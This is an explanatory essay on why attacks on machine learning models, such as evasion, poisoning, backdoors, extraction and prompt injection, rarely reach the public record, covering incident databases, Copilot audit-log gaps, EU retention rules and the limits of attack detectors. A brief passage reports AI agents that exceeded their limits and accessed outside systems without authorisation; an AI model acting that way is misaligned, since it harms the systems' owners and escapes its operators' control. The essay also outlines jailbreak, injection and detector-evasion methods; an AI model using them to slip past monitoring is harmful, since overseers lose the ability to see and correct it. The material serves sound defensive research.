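# Why attacks on machine learning models go undetected and unreported

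## Attacks on models and the public record of them

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's weights, a large set of internal numbers, until its answers fit the examples. The finished model can then handle new cases, such as sorting spam from ordinary mail, matching a face to a passport photograph or writing text on request. People have tried to fool such systems for about as long as anyone has relied on them. Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, point out that spammers and manipulators of recommendation systems were doing so decades ago. Researchers in the field of adversarial machine learning have since worked out many more ways to make models fail, to tamper with them and to copy them.

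Confirmed cases outside the laboratory are much harder to find. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, contrast the field's extensive academic literature with "relatively few documented operational incidents". Attackers may seldom target models because stealing a password is easier, or they may attack models but the public seldom hears about it. Either would leave few public records, so we can't tell from the number of records alone which is true. To go further, we need to know what an attack on a model is and how news of one would reach the public.

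### What counts as an attack

Pustozerova and colleagues use the definition of an attack from the international standard ISO/IEC 27000, which is an attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorisation. An attack on a model is therefore a deliberate attempt to make the model misbehave, to alter it, or to extract the model or its training data. This includes failed attempts but excludes accidents, however serious. A model-level compromise is the result of a successful attack on the model itself (its weights, training data or behaviour).

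*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) represents a model as a function *f* with parameters ω. Training adjusts ω so that *f*(*X*, ω) = *Y*, where *X* is the training inputs and *Y* is their correct labels. In use, the model receives new inputs *Xₜ*, and its owner hopes that *f*(*Xₜ*, ω) will be close to the correct answers *Yₜ*. Most attacks target one of these elements, so the notation helps distinguish the types of attack.

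In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input, *Xₜ*, until the trained model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. In 2019 security researchers took malicious programs that the antivirus product Cylance blocked and appended strings of text from a video game. Cylance's model then classified many of them as harmless. The case appears on the early *Case Studies Page* of MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

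Poisoning changes *X* or *Y* before or during training, so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, learned partly from the people who talked to it. Some of them sent it abusive messages, it began to produce abuse too, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. For example, a road sign classifier might read stop signs correctly unless they carry a small yellow sticker, in which case it classifies them as speed limit signs. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, but someone who can edit the model's weights can also insert one directly.

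In model extraction, the attacker sends many queries and collects the answers to obtain *f* itself or something that behaves like it. Training another model on those answers is usually called distillation. Researchers at Berkeley did this to the public translation services of Google, Bing and Systran. They built an imitation from the services' translations, then used it to design inputs that the real services mistranslated.

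Membership inference also uses queries, but to learn whether a particular record *x* was in the training set *X*. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who finds out that a neighbour's record was in *X* also learns the neighbour's diagnosis.

Weight theft means taking a model's parameters, ω. An intruder with an engineer's login can copy the file that holds them and then run the model anywhere without querying the owner's service.

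Prompt injection arrived with language models, which read instructions and data as one stream of text. The attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to make it act against its user or operator. In 2025 researchers showed that a single crafted email could lead Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, to leak confidential material without the recipient clicking anything. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak, has its own entry in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Pustozerova and colleagues liken prompt injection to poisoning, except that the tainted data arrives while the model is in use rather than during training.

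Security specialists classify these attacks by whether they damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) lists evasion under integrity, poisoning under integrity or availability, and extraction and membership inference under confidentiality. Attacks on confidentiality are harder to detect because the model keeps working normally, while an attack on integrity produces wrong answers that somebody might notice.

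### Breaches around the model, and crimes committed with one

Academic papers mostly study models in isolation, as *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) observes, but companies embed theirs in larger systems. These systems have servers, passwords and code libraries, which intruders can attack as they would in any other software. In one case on MITRE's early list, the facial recognition company Clearview AI had misconfigured a code repository, so an outsider could register an account and read the company's source code and access keys. This was an ordinary security flaw, and exploiting it did not require fooling, altering or copying a model. Theft of a model's weights is a borderline case because the method is usually a conventional intrusion, but it counts as an attack on a model because the thief takes the model itself.

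Crimes committed with AI make up another large group. A fraudster who clones a voice to deceive a relative uses a model to attack a person. In the agent incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, AI agents went beyond their intended limits and got into outside systems without authorisation, so the target was somebody else's system, not the model. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish safety work, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security work, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders.

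A single crime can belong to both categories. MITRE Engenuity (2024) cites the theft of $77 million from the Shanghai tax authority. The thieves used image-generation software to animate photographs of real people and fed the video to a facial recognition check, which accepted it and let them issue false invoices. The case counts as evasion because they deceived a deployed model, and it is one of the clearest known examples of a profitable attack on a model in use.

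Intent can also be hard to determine. Musser and colleagues give the example of someone who wears sunglasses in front of a face recognition camera, who may be attacking the system or may just be wearing them because it is sunny. Half of the experts whom Bieringer and colleagues consulted wanted any incident report to state the attacker's malicious intent, because an attack and a malfunction can otherwise look the same in the report.

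### The databases

Anyone who wants to count attacks on models starts from a handful of public collections. The largest is the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. It gathers news reports on harms from AI and on "hazards", meaning potential dangers. The AI Incident Database, which dates from November 2020, is the work of a non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Its editors group news reports about the same event into one incident. AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, catalogues weaknesses and failures that contributors submit. MITRE's ATLAS describes how adversaries attack AI systems and comes with a set of case studies. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) adds a small research collection.

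Bieringer and colleagues compared these sources in a table that they first compiled in June 2024 and later updated to July 2026.

| Collection | Entries, June 2024 | Entries, July 2026 | Main sources | Coverage of AI security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | over 1,000 | over 16,600 | Media, research papers | Mixed with ethical failures, ordinary security and offensive use of AI |
| AI Incident Database | 691 | over 1,500 | Media, research papers | Mixed in the same way |
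| AVID | 48 | over 1,500 | Media, research papers | Mixed in the same way |
| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 22 | 31 | Media, research papers | Mostly attacks on AI systems, real or staged |
| Grosse and colleagues | 32 | 32 | Earlier reports and new anonymous ones | AI security only |

The July 2026 figure of 31 case studies for ATLAS looks out of date. Trend Micro, a security company, gave the same total when MITRE accepted one of its case studies, and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) already list 33 for September 2025. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with industry partners had contributed more than 20 new ones by the following spring. The training body EC-Council puts the total at 57, which is consistent with those additions.

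*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's public website. A count above 1,500 a few months later may reflect a bulk import or a different way of counting, but is very unlikely to reflect a thirtyfold rise in attacks. Not all the entries are about attacks, either. One of the two reports it found from 2025 describes bias in a program for judging the tone of a text, which rated the sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country named.

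The large collections have the same problem. Musser and colleagues noted in 2023 that most entries in the AI Incident Database describe failures or misuse, and that deliberate manipulation of a model is the exception. Krawczyk and colleagues' examples include a car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm behind a "flash crash" and a face recognition match that contributed to a wrongful arrest. The database has optional fields for attacker intent and failure mode that could help identify the attacks, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that these are empty in most reports. Someone would therefore have to read the 1,500 entries to count the attacks among them.

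ATLAS comes closest to a list of attacks, but its case studies include demonstrations by researchers and by red teams, the specialists whom organisations employ to attack their own systems. MITRE now grades the evidence behind each technique in ATLAS. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if a red team has made it work on a realistic system, and "realized" only if an adversary has used it in a real incident. These grades apply to techniques rather than to cases, so readers of the case studies have to separate demonstrations such as the Cylance bypass from real attacks such as the Shanghai theft themselves.

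A CVE number likewise shows that a vulnerability exists, but not that anyone has exploited it. Bieringer and colleagues argue that, for models, this leaves out the interesting part. Everyone in the field knows that most models are vulnerable to most of the known attacks, but nobody knows how often attackers exploit this.

Krawczyk and colleagues cite two larger figures. One is from an analysis of 500 adversarial attacks, attributed to an ATLAS dataset, and the other is from an analysis of 89 real-world attack scenarios drawn from ATLAS and the AI Incident Database. The 89 is plausible as a combined count. The 500 is nearly nine times even the highest count of ATLAS case studies, so it cannot be a count of those, and it would be a mistake to quote it as a number of documented incidents.

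### Why press articles set a ceiling

Most of these collections depend on what somebody has already published. Suppose that criminals learn to shape payments so that a bank's fraud model lets them through, and the bank finds out six months later. The evidence is in the bank's own logs. If the bank keeps quiet, reporters have no story and the editors of the AI Incident Database have no article to index, so the attack is not counted. The criminals are unlikely to disclose it, since they benefit while the model remains unrepaired, and the customers see at most a refunded payment. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database, AVID and the OECD monitor hold only what people have reported publicly or submitted voluntarily. Even if the OECD monitor grew another sixteenfold by collecting more articles, it would not include the bank's case.

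The press covers only some of the events that become public. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which is about AI systems that deceive their users, argues that news coverage favours novel, emotive or human-interest stories and tends to leave out technical incidents in which nobody dies. Most attacks on models are incidents of this kind. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) describes a further bias towards large companies in the English-speaking world. All of these biases would make the press less likely to cover an evasion attack on a mid-sized insurer in Portugal.

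Growth in the totals is also hard to interpret. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how widely AI is used, and how often a given amount of use leads to harm. Any of these could explain why the AI Incident Database more than doubled between the two dates in the table. Entries also vary widely in how many events they represent. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for conversations in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found twelve matching entries for 2025. They estimated that these represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations.

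One remedy is to let victims report directly and in confidence. In October 2024, MITRE and more than 15 companies launched an AI Incident Sharing initiative that lets organisations share anonymised accounts of attacks and accidents (MITRE, 2024). These reports do not depend on press coverage, but they may never become public. The AI Risk Database, an earlier effort that accepted direct submissions and covered only AI security, had just four entries in June 2024.

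### Thirty-two incidents

Grosse and colleagues tried to fill the gap by hand, combining incidents from earlier reports with newly collected ones for a total of 32. Bieringer and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that project, classify its source as anonymous reports and know of no other collection devoted to AI security. Anonymity matters because a company that will not speak to a newspaper may still answer a researcher who promises not to name it. A survey of 139 practitioners had already found attacks that the media never covered.

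Grosse and colleagues examined what the attackers in the 32 cases had targeted and wanted, what had made the attacks possible, and what might have prevented them. Many of the incidents resulted mainly from neglect of established good practice in security and privacy. For direct attacks on a model, they thought tighter control over who may use it could help somewhat, but they found little research on what good practice would be.

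Their main complaint is that published accounts of incidents lack crucial information about the company and the AI application. Outsiders therefore cannot tell why the attacker chose that target, and often cannot tell how other companies could prevent a similar attack. Thirty-two cases with these gaps are not enough to estimate how common attacks are, but they show that attacks happen and that some become known only when a researcher asks about them.

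Bieringer and colleagues have since drawn up a reporting form that would close the gaps. It covers the model and its intended use, the origins of its data, weights and code, who had access to what, which defences were in place and failed, what harm followed, and whether the same attack would work elsewhere. Three of them tried the form on five incidents from existing databases and agreed fairly well (a mean overlap of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), though they disagreed most about harm. Some early readers called the form bureaucratic and objected that it included questions the person reporting could not answer or whose answers the company would not want to disclose.

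### From attack to public report

An attack on a deployed model usually reaches one of these collections through a reporting chain of five steps. First, the system must record the inputs, queries or file changes that made up the attack. Second, a person or an automatic monitor must flag something in that record as unusual. Third, someone must recognise the flagged event as an attack, even though a bug, a bad batch of data or an unusual customer would explain it just as well. Fourth, the organisation must disclose what it found to someone outside. Fifth, an editor, researcher or official must collect the disclosure and make it available to the public. Mengesha and colleagues describe a similar funnel, with filters for attribution, disclosure and capture. An attack that fails at any step never enters the public record, so the losses compound along the chain. A few attacks skip most of the steps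 because they happen in public, as when Twitter users attacked Tay. The theft of weights and slow extraction are not publicly visible, so they usually enter the record only through the chain.

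## What is and is not logged when a model runs

A log is a file to which a program adds an entry whenever something happens, such as a login, a payment or a user's question to a model. For many attacks on models, the log is the only evidence. Answering queries does not usually change a model's weights, so if nobody logged an attacker's extraction queries, examining the model later can't recover them. Poisoning and backdoors do change the weights, but the weights don't show who changed them, when, or with which data.

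### The records an investigator would want

Suppose a company's office assistant, which runs on a language model, emails a customer list to an address nobody recognises. The investigator suspects prompt injection. If that is the cause, the user's own question will probably look innocent, so the investigator needs the full context, meaning all the text available to the model when it acted: the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, and every web page, file or email that the software fetched. The fetched documents must be saved as they were at that moment, since an attacker can remove the injected instruction from a web page the next day. The investigator also needs the output, the model's calls to tools (other programs it can operate, such as the email system) and the version of the model, because a newer version may ignore the same instruction.

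Many assistants keep notes between sessions, and an attacker can plant an instruction in those notes months before it takes effect. Without a history of what the assistant wrote to its notes, the log from the time of the damage shows only an assistant following them. If the problem arose in training, the investigator needs a record of where each piece of training data came from and when it was added.

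We can compare this list with what a large company keeps, because Microsoft publishes a description of the audit records its Copilot assistants generate.

| Record | What it would show | Microsoft's Copilot audit record |
|---|---|---|
| Full input and context | The malicious instruction or altered input | Message identifiers, no text |
| Output | What the model did wrong | Message identifiers, no text |
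| Model version | Which model to test again | Model name and version |
| Retrieved documents | Where an injected instruction came from | Names and locations, no contents |
| Tool calls | What the model did to other systems | Plugin names, and whether Copilot read, created or modified a file |
| Memory writes | Instructions planted earlier | No common field |
| Training-data provenance | The source of poisoned records | Outside the scope of a usage log |

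Such a record can show that an employee used Copilot at a certain time and that Copilot opened a certain spreadsheet, but not why. The chat text is stored elsewhere. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes finding it in encoded form in the user's mailbox, where compliance staff can retrieve it. For assistants that companies build themselves, Microsoft documents a separate tool that "attempts to retrieve the chat text". An investigator has to combine these sources, and cannot do so if any of them has expired.

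The audit record also has two yes-or-no flags, one for an attempt to bypass the model's safety rules and one for an instruction injected in a document. Both depend on Microsoft's detector catching the attack as it happens. If the detector misses the attack, the entry looks the same as one for ordinary use.

Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, need a longer list. Pustozerova and colleagues drew one up from the comments of 23 experts. Their starting point is that an incident with an agent is a sequence of steps rather than a single question and answer, so the record must cover the whole sequence. It should include:

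- every message between the agent and its user, and the reasoning the agent wrote along the way
- all data it read and all changes it made, with the origin or version of anything from outside
- the tools it could have used and the tools it did use, with the exact arguments and responses
- the identity under which it acted, and the chain of people or agents who passed the task to it
- the messages between agents, where several worked together
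- how much freedom its designers allowed it, and how much it had in practice

Comparing what was possible with what happened helps to find the cause. A harmful email may come from a faulty tool, a sound tool called with the wrong arguments, or a sound tool used by an agent that had read an injected instruction. Pustozerova and colleagues also want the context stored in a tamper-proof format, because it may vanish once the task ends and a compromised agent might edit its own logs. They call the scheme preliminary and leave open how much activity before and after an incident the log should cover.

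### Why the rest goes missing

Storage is the most obvious reason not to log everything, but it is a weak one for plain text. A service that handles a million requests a day, each with about 10,000 tokens (fragments of words), produces roughly 40 gigabytes of text a day, and six months of it would fit on one large hard disk. Agents can produce far more, because an agent may take 50 steps on a task and reread its accumulated context at each one. If the context averages 50,000 tokens, saving a full copy at every step takes 10 megabytes per task, and a million tasks a day fill about 1.8 petabytes in six months. If the context grows steadily, storing only the additions would reduce this about 25-fold, but an investigator could then reconstruct a late step only if all the earlier pieces were intact. Pustozerova and colleagues list reducing log volume without losing tamper resistance as an open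 research problem.

Pricing also affects which logs companies keep. Microsoft includes logs of its own Copilots in its standard auditing. For other companies' AI applications, customers must switch logging on, and Microsoft charges for each record and keeps it for 180 days. A company whose staff use both Copilot and a rival's chatbot may therefore have logs only for Copilot.

Privacy is a better reason to log less. Under the data minimisation principle in European data protection law, an organisation should hold no more personal data than its purpose requires, and employees put personal and confidential information into prompts. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft keeps prompts and answers out of the general audit log because any administrator, or anyone who stole an administrator's password, could read them there. Office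 365 for IT Pros adds that opponents in a lawsuit could demand files merely because Copilot had consulted them, so a legal department also has a reason to log less.

Some customers go further and sign contracts under which the model's provider keeps no text. OpenAI and Anthropic currently set the following terms for companies whose software connects to their models through an API.

| Arrangement | How long the text lasts | Who holds it |
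|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Not beyond the request | Only the customer, if it keeps a copy |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Long enough to compare related interactions | The customer |
| Anthropic, standard | Up to 30 days | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, legacy zero data retention | Not beyond the answer | Only the customer, if it keeps a copy |
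| Anthropic, strongest models | 30 days | Anthropic or the cloud company |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | A rolling window | The customer, if it chooses its own storage |

These general rules have many exceptions. OpenAI must approve a customer for zero retention and can withdraw it for particular models. Features that need a history, such as stored conversations, keep their contents until someone deletes them, regardless of the contract. Anthropic's *API and data retention* excludes agents that Anthropic hosts from zero retention, because their transcripts persist until the customer deletes them. Even with zero retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, programs that sort traffic into harmless and suspicious, but not the text itself.

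Anthropic and OpenAI both found in 2026 that zero retention left them unable to see certain attacks. From 9 June Anthropic required 30-day retention for use of its strongest models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Each variation may look odd but harmless, and the attack becomes visible only when the requests are compared. Regulated companies objected to the retention rule. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI offered them an alternative on 19 August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automatic checks across related interactions. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, and OpenAI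 receives only a signal about the type of activity. In September Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar scheme, in which the warnings go to the customer.

The companies designed these schemes mainly against customers who misuse a model, but the same reasoning applies to model extraction. No single query in an extraction attack needs to look strange. A provider that discards queries after answering them can still count them from its billing data, but can't see what they had in common. Moving the logs to the customer preserves that evidence, but if the attacker is the customer, or has the customer's stolen credentials, the transcript of the extraction sits in storage that the provider's staff cannot read. Approval procedures make it less likely that a customer is an attacker, and Anthropic monitors for signs of stolen credentials.

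Even when the text is kept, the company that has it may not be the one that needs it. Many businesses rent a model through a cloud company rather than from its developer. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, Amazon processes the data and any retained text stays in its environment, so Anthropic cannot simply look up what someone asked its model there. Tools add more parties, and OpenAI warns that data sent to an outside tool falls under that tool's own retention policy. For the office assistant that leaked the customer list, the evidence might be spread across the employer, the cloud company, the email service and whoever ran the website with the hidden instruction. Pustozerova and colleagues add that the clocks on such systems may show different times, which makes it harder to put the log entries in order.

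Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine, and the developer has no record of its use unless the operator sends one. The only logs are those the operator chooses to keep, and a small firm or hobbyist may keep none. Attackers can also practise on a private copy until they find an input that works, then send it once to a company that runs the same model. Even a complete log at that company will contain none of the failed attempts that might have given the attacker away, only the one successful input.

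### Two gaps in Microsoft's logs

The missing records described so far are ones that somebody decided not to keep. In two cases at Microsoft, customers lacked records they had good reason to believe were being kept.

On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman of Pistachio, a company that sells security training, was testing a product that relies on Microsoft's audit log when he noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes read a file without the log showing it. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, a user could cause this deliberately by wording the request in a certain way. The log then recorded the conversation but did not name the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way. Because Korman came across the problem by accident, he concluded that the logs of ordinary customers were probably wrong too.

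Korman reported the flaw at once. Microsoft began trying to reproduce it on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed. On 2 August Microsoft told him that the full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the next day. When he asked for a CVE number, Microsoft replied that it assigned these only when customers had to take action. This contradicted its own policy in *Toward greater transparency* (2024), which promised CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services whether or not customers had to act. Korman pointed this out, and Microsoft answered that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical". On 14 August it told him that it did not plan to tell customers about the flaw.

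The source for Microsoft's reasons is the messages that Korman quotes, and Microsoft's closest public statement is its 2024 policy. Korman accepts that the decision fitted that policy but argues that the policy is too narrow. The CVE programme's rules recommend an entry if a flaw could cause significant harm or if anyone besides the supplier needs to assess the risk. A hospital that relies on the audit log to show who opened patient files needs to assess that risk. Korman's reading of the rules seems right to me, though they use the word "should" and leave the judgement to the supplier.

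heise online's *AI assistant* adds that Michael Bargury, founder of an AI start-up, had shown the flaw at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, a year before the fix. Office 365 for IT Pros tested Copilot after the repair and found the file names back in the log. The repair can't fill in the entries for the months before it. Korman does not report that anyone exploited the gap, and a customer who wanted to check would have to consult the log with the missing entries. The case is in the public record because he wrote about it: AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* rests on a single report, which is his article.

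The second case concerns Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own assistants. Microsoft promised in its documentation to log every change to an assistant's important settings. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes tests from 29 August 2025 in which four kinds of change were not logged: changing who must sign in, changing the settings for the detailed conversation log, sharing the assistant, and publishing a new version. Someone with editing rights could therefore have opened an assistant to anonymous visitors and switched off its conversation log, with no record of either change. The ordinary Copilot log would not have recorded the visitors' conversations either, because it covers only signed-in users.

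Datadog reported this on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced the problem, rated it "important" and had all four events working by early October. On 13 November Datadog found that two of them had stopped again. Microsoft promised another fix for mid-January 2026, after which one of the two was logged some of the time. On 2 March Microsoft said it could not reproduce the fault, but both events were still unreliable when Datadog published on 10 March. Sign-in logs still showed who had used Copilot Studio while events were missing, so an investigator could list the people who might have changed an assistant but could not tell what they had changed.

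In at least one earlier gap of this kind, the field for consulted files was empty whenever someone used Copilot in a meeting until March 2024. Microsoft acknowledged this in *MC720180*, a notice to administrators announcing the improvement. In all three cases the log existed and looked normal, and a customer could find the fault only by doing something and checking whether the log recorded it. Few customers test their logs this way, and security companies made both of the later discoveries while working on something else.

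### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are either stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as biometrics, employment, education and law enforcement, or AI inside products that already fall under safety legislation, such as medical devices and machinery. The Act splits the logging duty across three provisions.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the purposes of the logs, which include identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, spotting substantial modifications and monitoring the system once it is on the market. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market, to keep the logs for a period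 that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. The appliedAI Institute explains that Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

The provider's duty to keep logs has two limits. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* shows that it covers logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", so a provider whose customers run the system on their own servers may have nothing to keep. The Act's six-month retention period also applies only unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise, so data minimisation can shorten it.

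None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed them in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Until then, what a company logs depends mostly on its contracts, its other legal obligations and its own judgement.

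Pustozerova and colleagues doubt that the articles, even where they apply, will be enough for agents. The articles do not prescribe fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, so a provider might comply with a log that lacks most of the items listed above. They also warn that the six months may end before anyone recognises a compromise that an attacker introduced gradually. Duties to report incidents are separate, but a company can report only what it can still reconstruct.

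### How often the log outlives the delay

A simple model shows how much the six-month minimum matters. Let *T* be the discovery delay, the time between an attack and the moment the victim notices it, and let *L* be the time for which the company keeps its logs. The entry for the attack still exists at discovery if *T* is no greater than *L*. If *T* follows an exponential distribution with mean *μ*, the probability of this is

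P(*T* ≤ *L*) = 1 − e^(−*L*/*μ*).

With a mean delay of 12 months and logs kept for 6 months, the log still exists when the victim learns of the attack in about 39% of cases (1 − e^(−0.5)) and is gone in the other 61%. The next table varies the delay and the retention period, counting 30 days as one month.

| Logs last | Mean delay 3 months | Mean delay 12 months | Mean delay 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
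| 1 month | 28% | 8% | 4% |
| 6 months | 86% | 39% | 22% |
| 12 months | 98% | 63% | 39% |
| 24 months | over 99% | 86% | 63% |

The 12-month mean time to discovery is an assumption. If victims usually notice an attack within weeks, keeping logs for six months is ample. At a mean of 12 months, a company would need to keep logs for about 28 months to have a 90% chance of still having the entry, and a 30-day log would still have it in only one case in twelve. The exponential distribution also assumes that an attack hidden for a year is as likely to be discovered in the next month as a new one. In practice, victims probably discover the easy cases early and may never discover the hard ones. If so, keeping logs longer would help less than the table suggests.

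The full trail of a slow attack is less likely to survive. Suppose an attacker adds poisoned records over three months. The victim must notice within three months of the last one, before the earliest log entries expire. If the mean delay from the last poisoned record to detection is again 12 months, the probability of this is 1 − e^(−0.25), or about 22%. In another 17% of cases, the investigator would find the later part of the attack but not the beginning, which may be where the logs showed how the attacker got in.

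Retention periods also depend on whether automated monitoring flagged the activity at the time. Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, but it normally deletes the rest within 30 days. This is sensible for privacy, but it means that records of unflagged attacks are deleted soonest, even though the victims of those attacks are likely to need the records latest.

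## Why manipulated inputs are hard to spot

Even if the log holds every input an attacker sent, someone still has to notice those inputs among the ordinary ones. Nobody can read millions of entries a day, so companies use detectors, programs that score how suspicious each input looks and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless inputs. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs that the detector flags.

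### Evasion

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) traces evasion back to the mid-2000s, when researchers got spam past filters by slightly changing its wording. In 2014 another group showed that a change too small for a person to see could make a neural network misclassify a picture. Researchers call such an input an adversarial example. Anyone checking the log would see an ordinary picture, so a detector has to find a difference that people can't see.

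In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors that other researchers had proposed over the previous year. Three used a second neural network trained to tell natural images from manipulated ones. Three looked for unusual statistical properties using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. Two applied other statistical tests, and two relied on blurring or randomness.

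Some of these detectors did well against an attacker who didn't know about them. On images of handwritten digits, two of the second-network detectors caught at least 98% of adversarial examples. The same approach did worse on small colour photographs, where catching 70% of the attacks meant also flagging 40% of the harmless images. Carlini and Wagner then attacked each detector with full knowledge of how it worked, and all ten failed. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. One of the detectors that had caught 98% of the earlier attacks caught none of the new ones, and the attacker had to distort the digits only about 10% more than if there had been no detector.

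A detector is a model that computes a score from the input. An attacker who knows how it computes the score can look for an image that fools the classifier and also gets a low score from the detector. The detectors' designers had found real differences between natural images and the adversarial examples they had, but these differences came from the particular attacks used to make those examples, and other adversarial examples lacked them.

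Ten failures don't prove that an eleventh detector would fail too. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason for doubt. Call a detector robust at distance ε for an image *x* if it labels *x* correctly and, for every altered version of *x* within distance ε, either gives the right label or rejects the image. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never needs to reject anything and withstands changes of up to ε/2. Given an image *x̂* that an attacker may have altered, the classifier does the following:

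1. It runs the detector on *x̂*. If the detector accepts the image, the classifier gives the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects *x̂*, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and gives that image's label.

If the attacker moved the image by at most ε/2, the original *x* lies inside the search area. The detector accepts *x*, so the search always finds an image that the detector accepts. That image is within ε/2 of *x̂*, and *x̂* is within ε/2 of *x*, so the image is at most ε from *x*. The detector is robust at that distance, so any image it accepts there has the right label. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

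Researchers can use the theorem to check claims about detectors. One paper reported a detector that was robust on 75% of colour photographs against changes of size 2.9. This implies a classifier that is right on 75% of them against changes of size 1.45, but the best known classifier was right on only 30%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied a classifier far better than any known, although none of the papers claimed a breakthrough. Most of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

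The search in step 2 is far too slow to run in practice, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast, robust detector in cases where nobody can build a fast, robust classifier. Tramèr doubts that this gap will help anyone build one, because the evidence suggests that robust classifiers lack data rather than computing power, but the proof doesn't establish this. The theorem also needs a measure of distance under which the combined size of two changes is never more than the sum of their separate sizes. The usual measure for adversarial patches, such as a sticker on a road sign, doesn't have this property. Many real attacks don't make small changes to a genuine input. The Shanghai tax thieves, for example, showed the face recognition check a fabricated video. The theorem is also about the worst case, so a detector that fails against an expert may still catch a careless attacker.

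### Prompt injection

Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which an attacker typed a command into a field meant for data and the database ran it. Engineers solved it by sending commands and data separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the same fix isn't available for language models. A model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it, so it has no separate channel for commands.

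A detector that screens a model's inputs has to distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones, and the wording alone may not be enough to tell them apart. "Please send the updated customer list to this address" is a normal request from a manager but an attack if it comes from a stranger. Web pages are also full of legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. Their proof hides the harmful instruction in a puzzle that takes a fixed amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't because it must use much less computation than the model. The result depends on standard assumptions from cryptography, and Ball and colleagues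 accept that the models in the proof are contrived. No filter can therefore be guaranteed to work for every model, but the proof is little help in estimating how often filters fail on the models people use.

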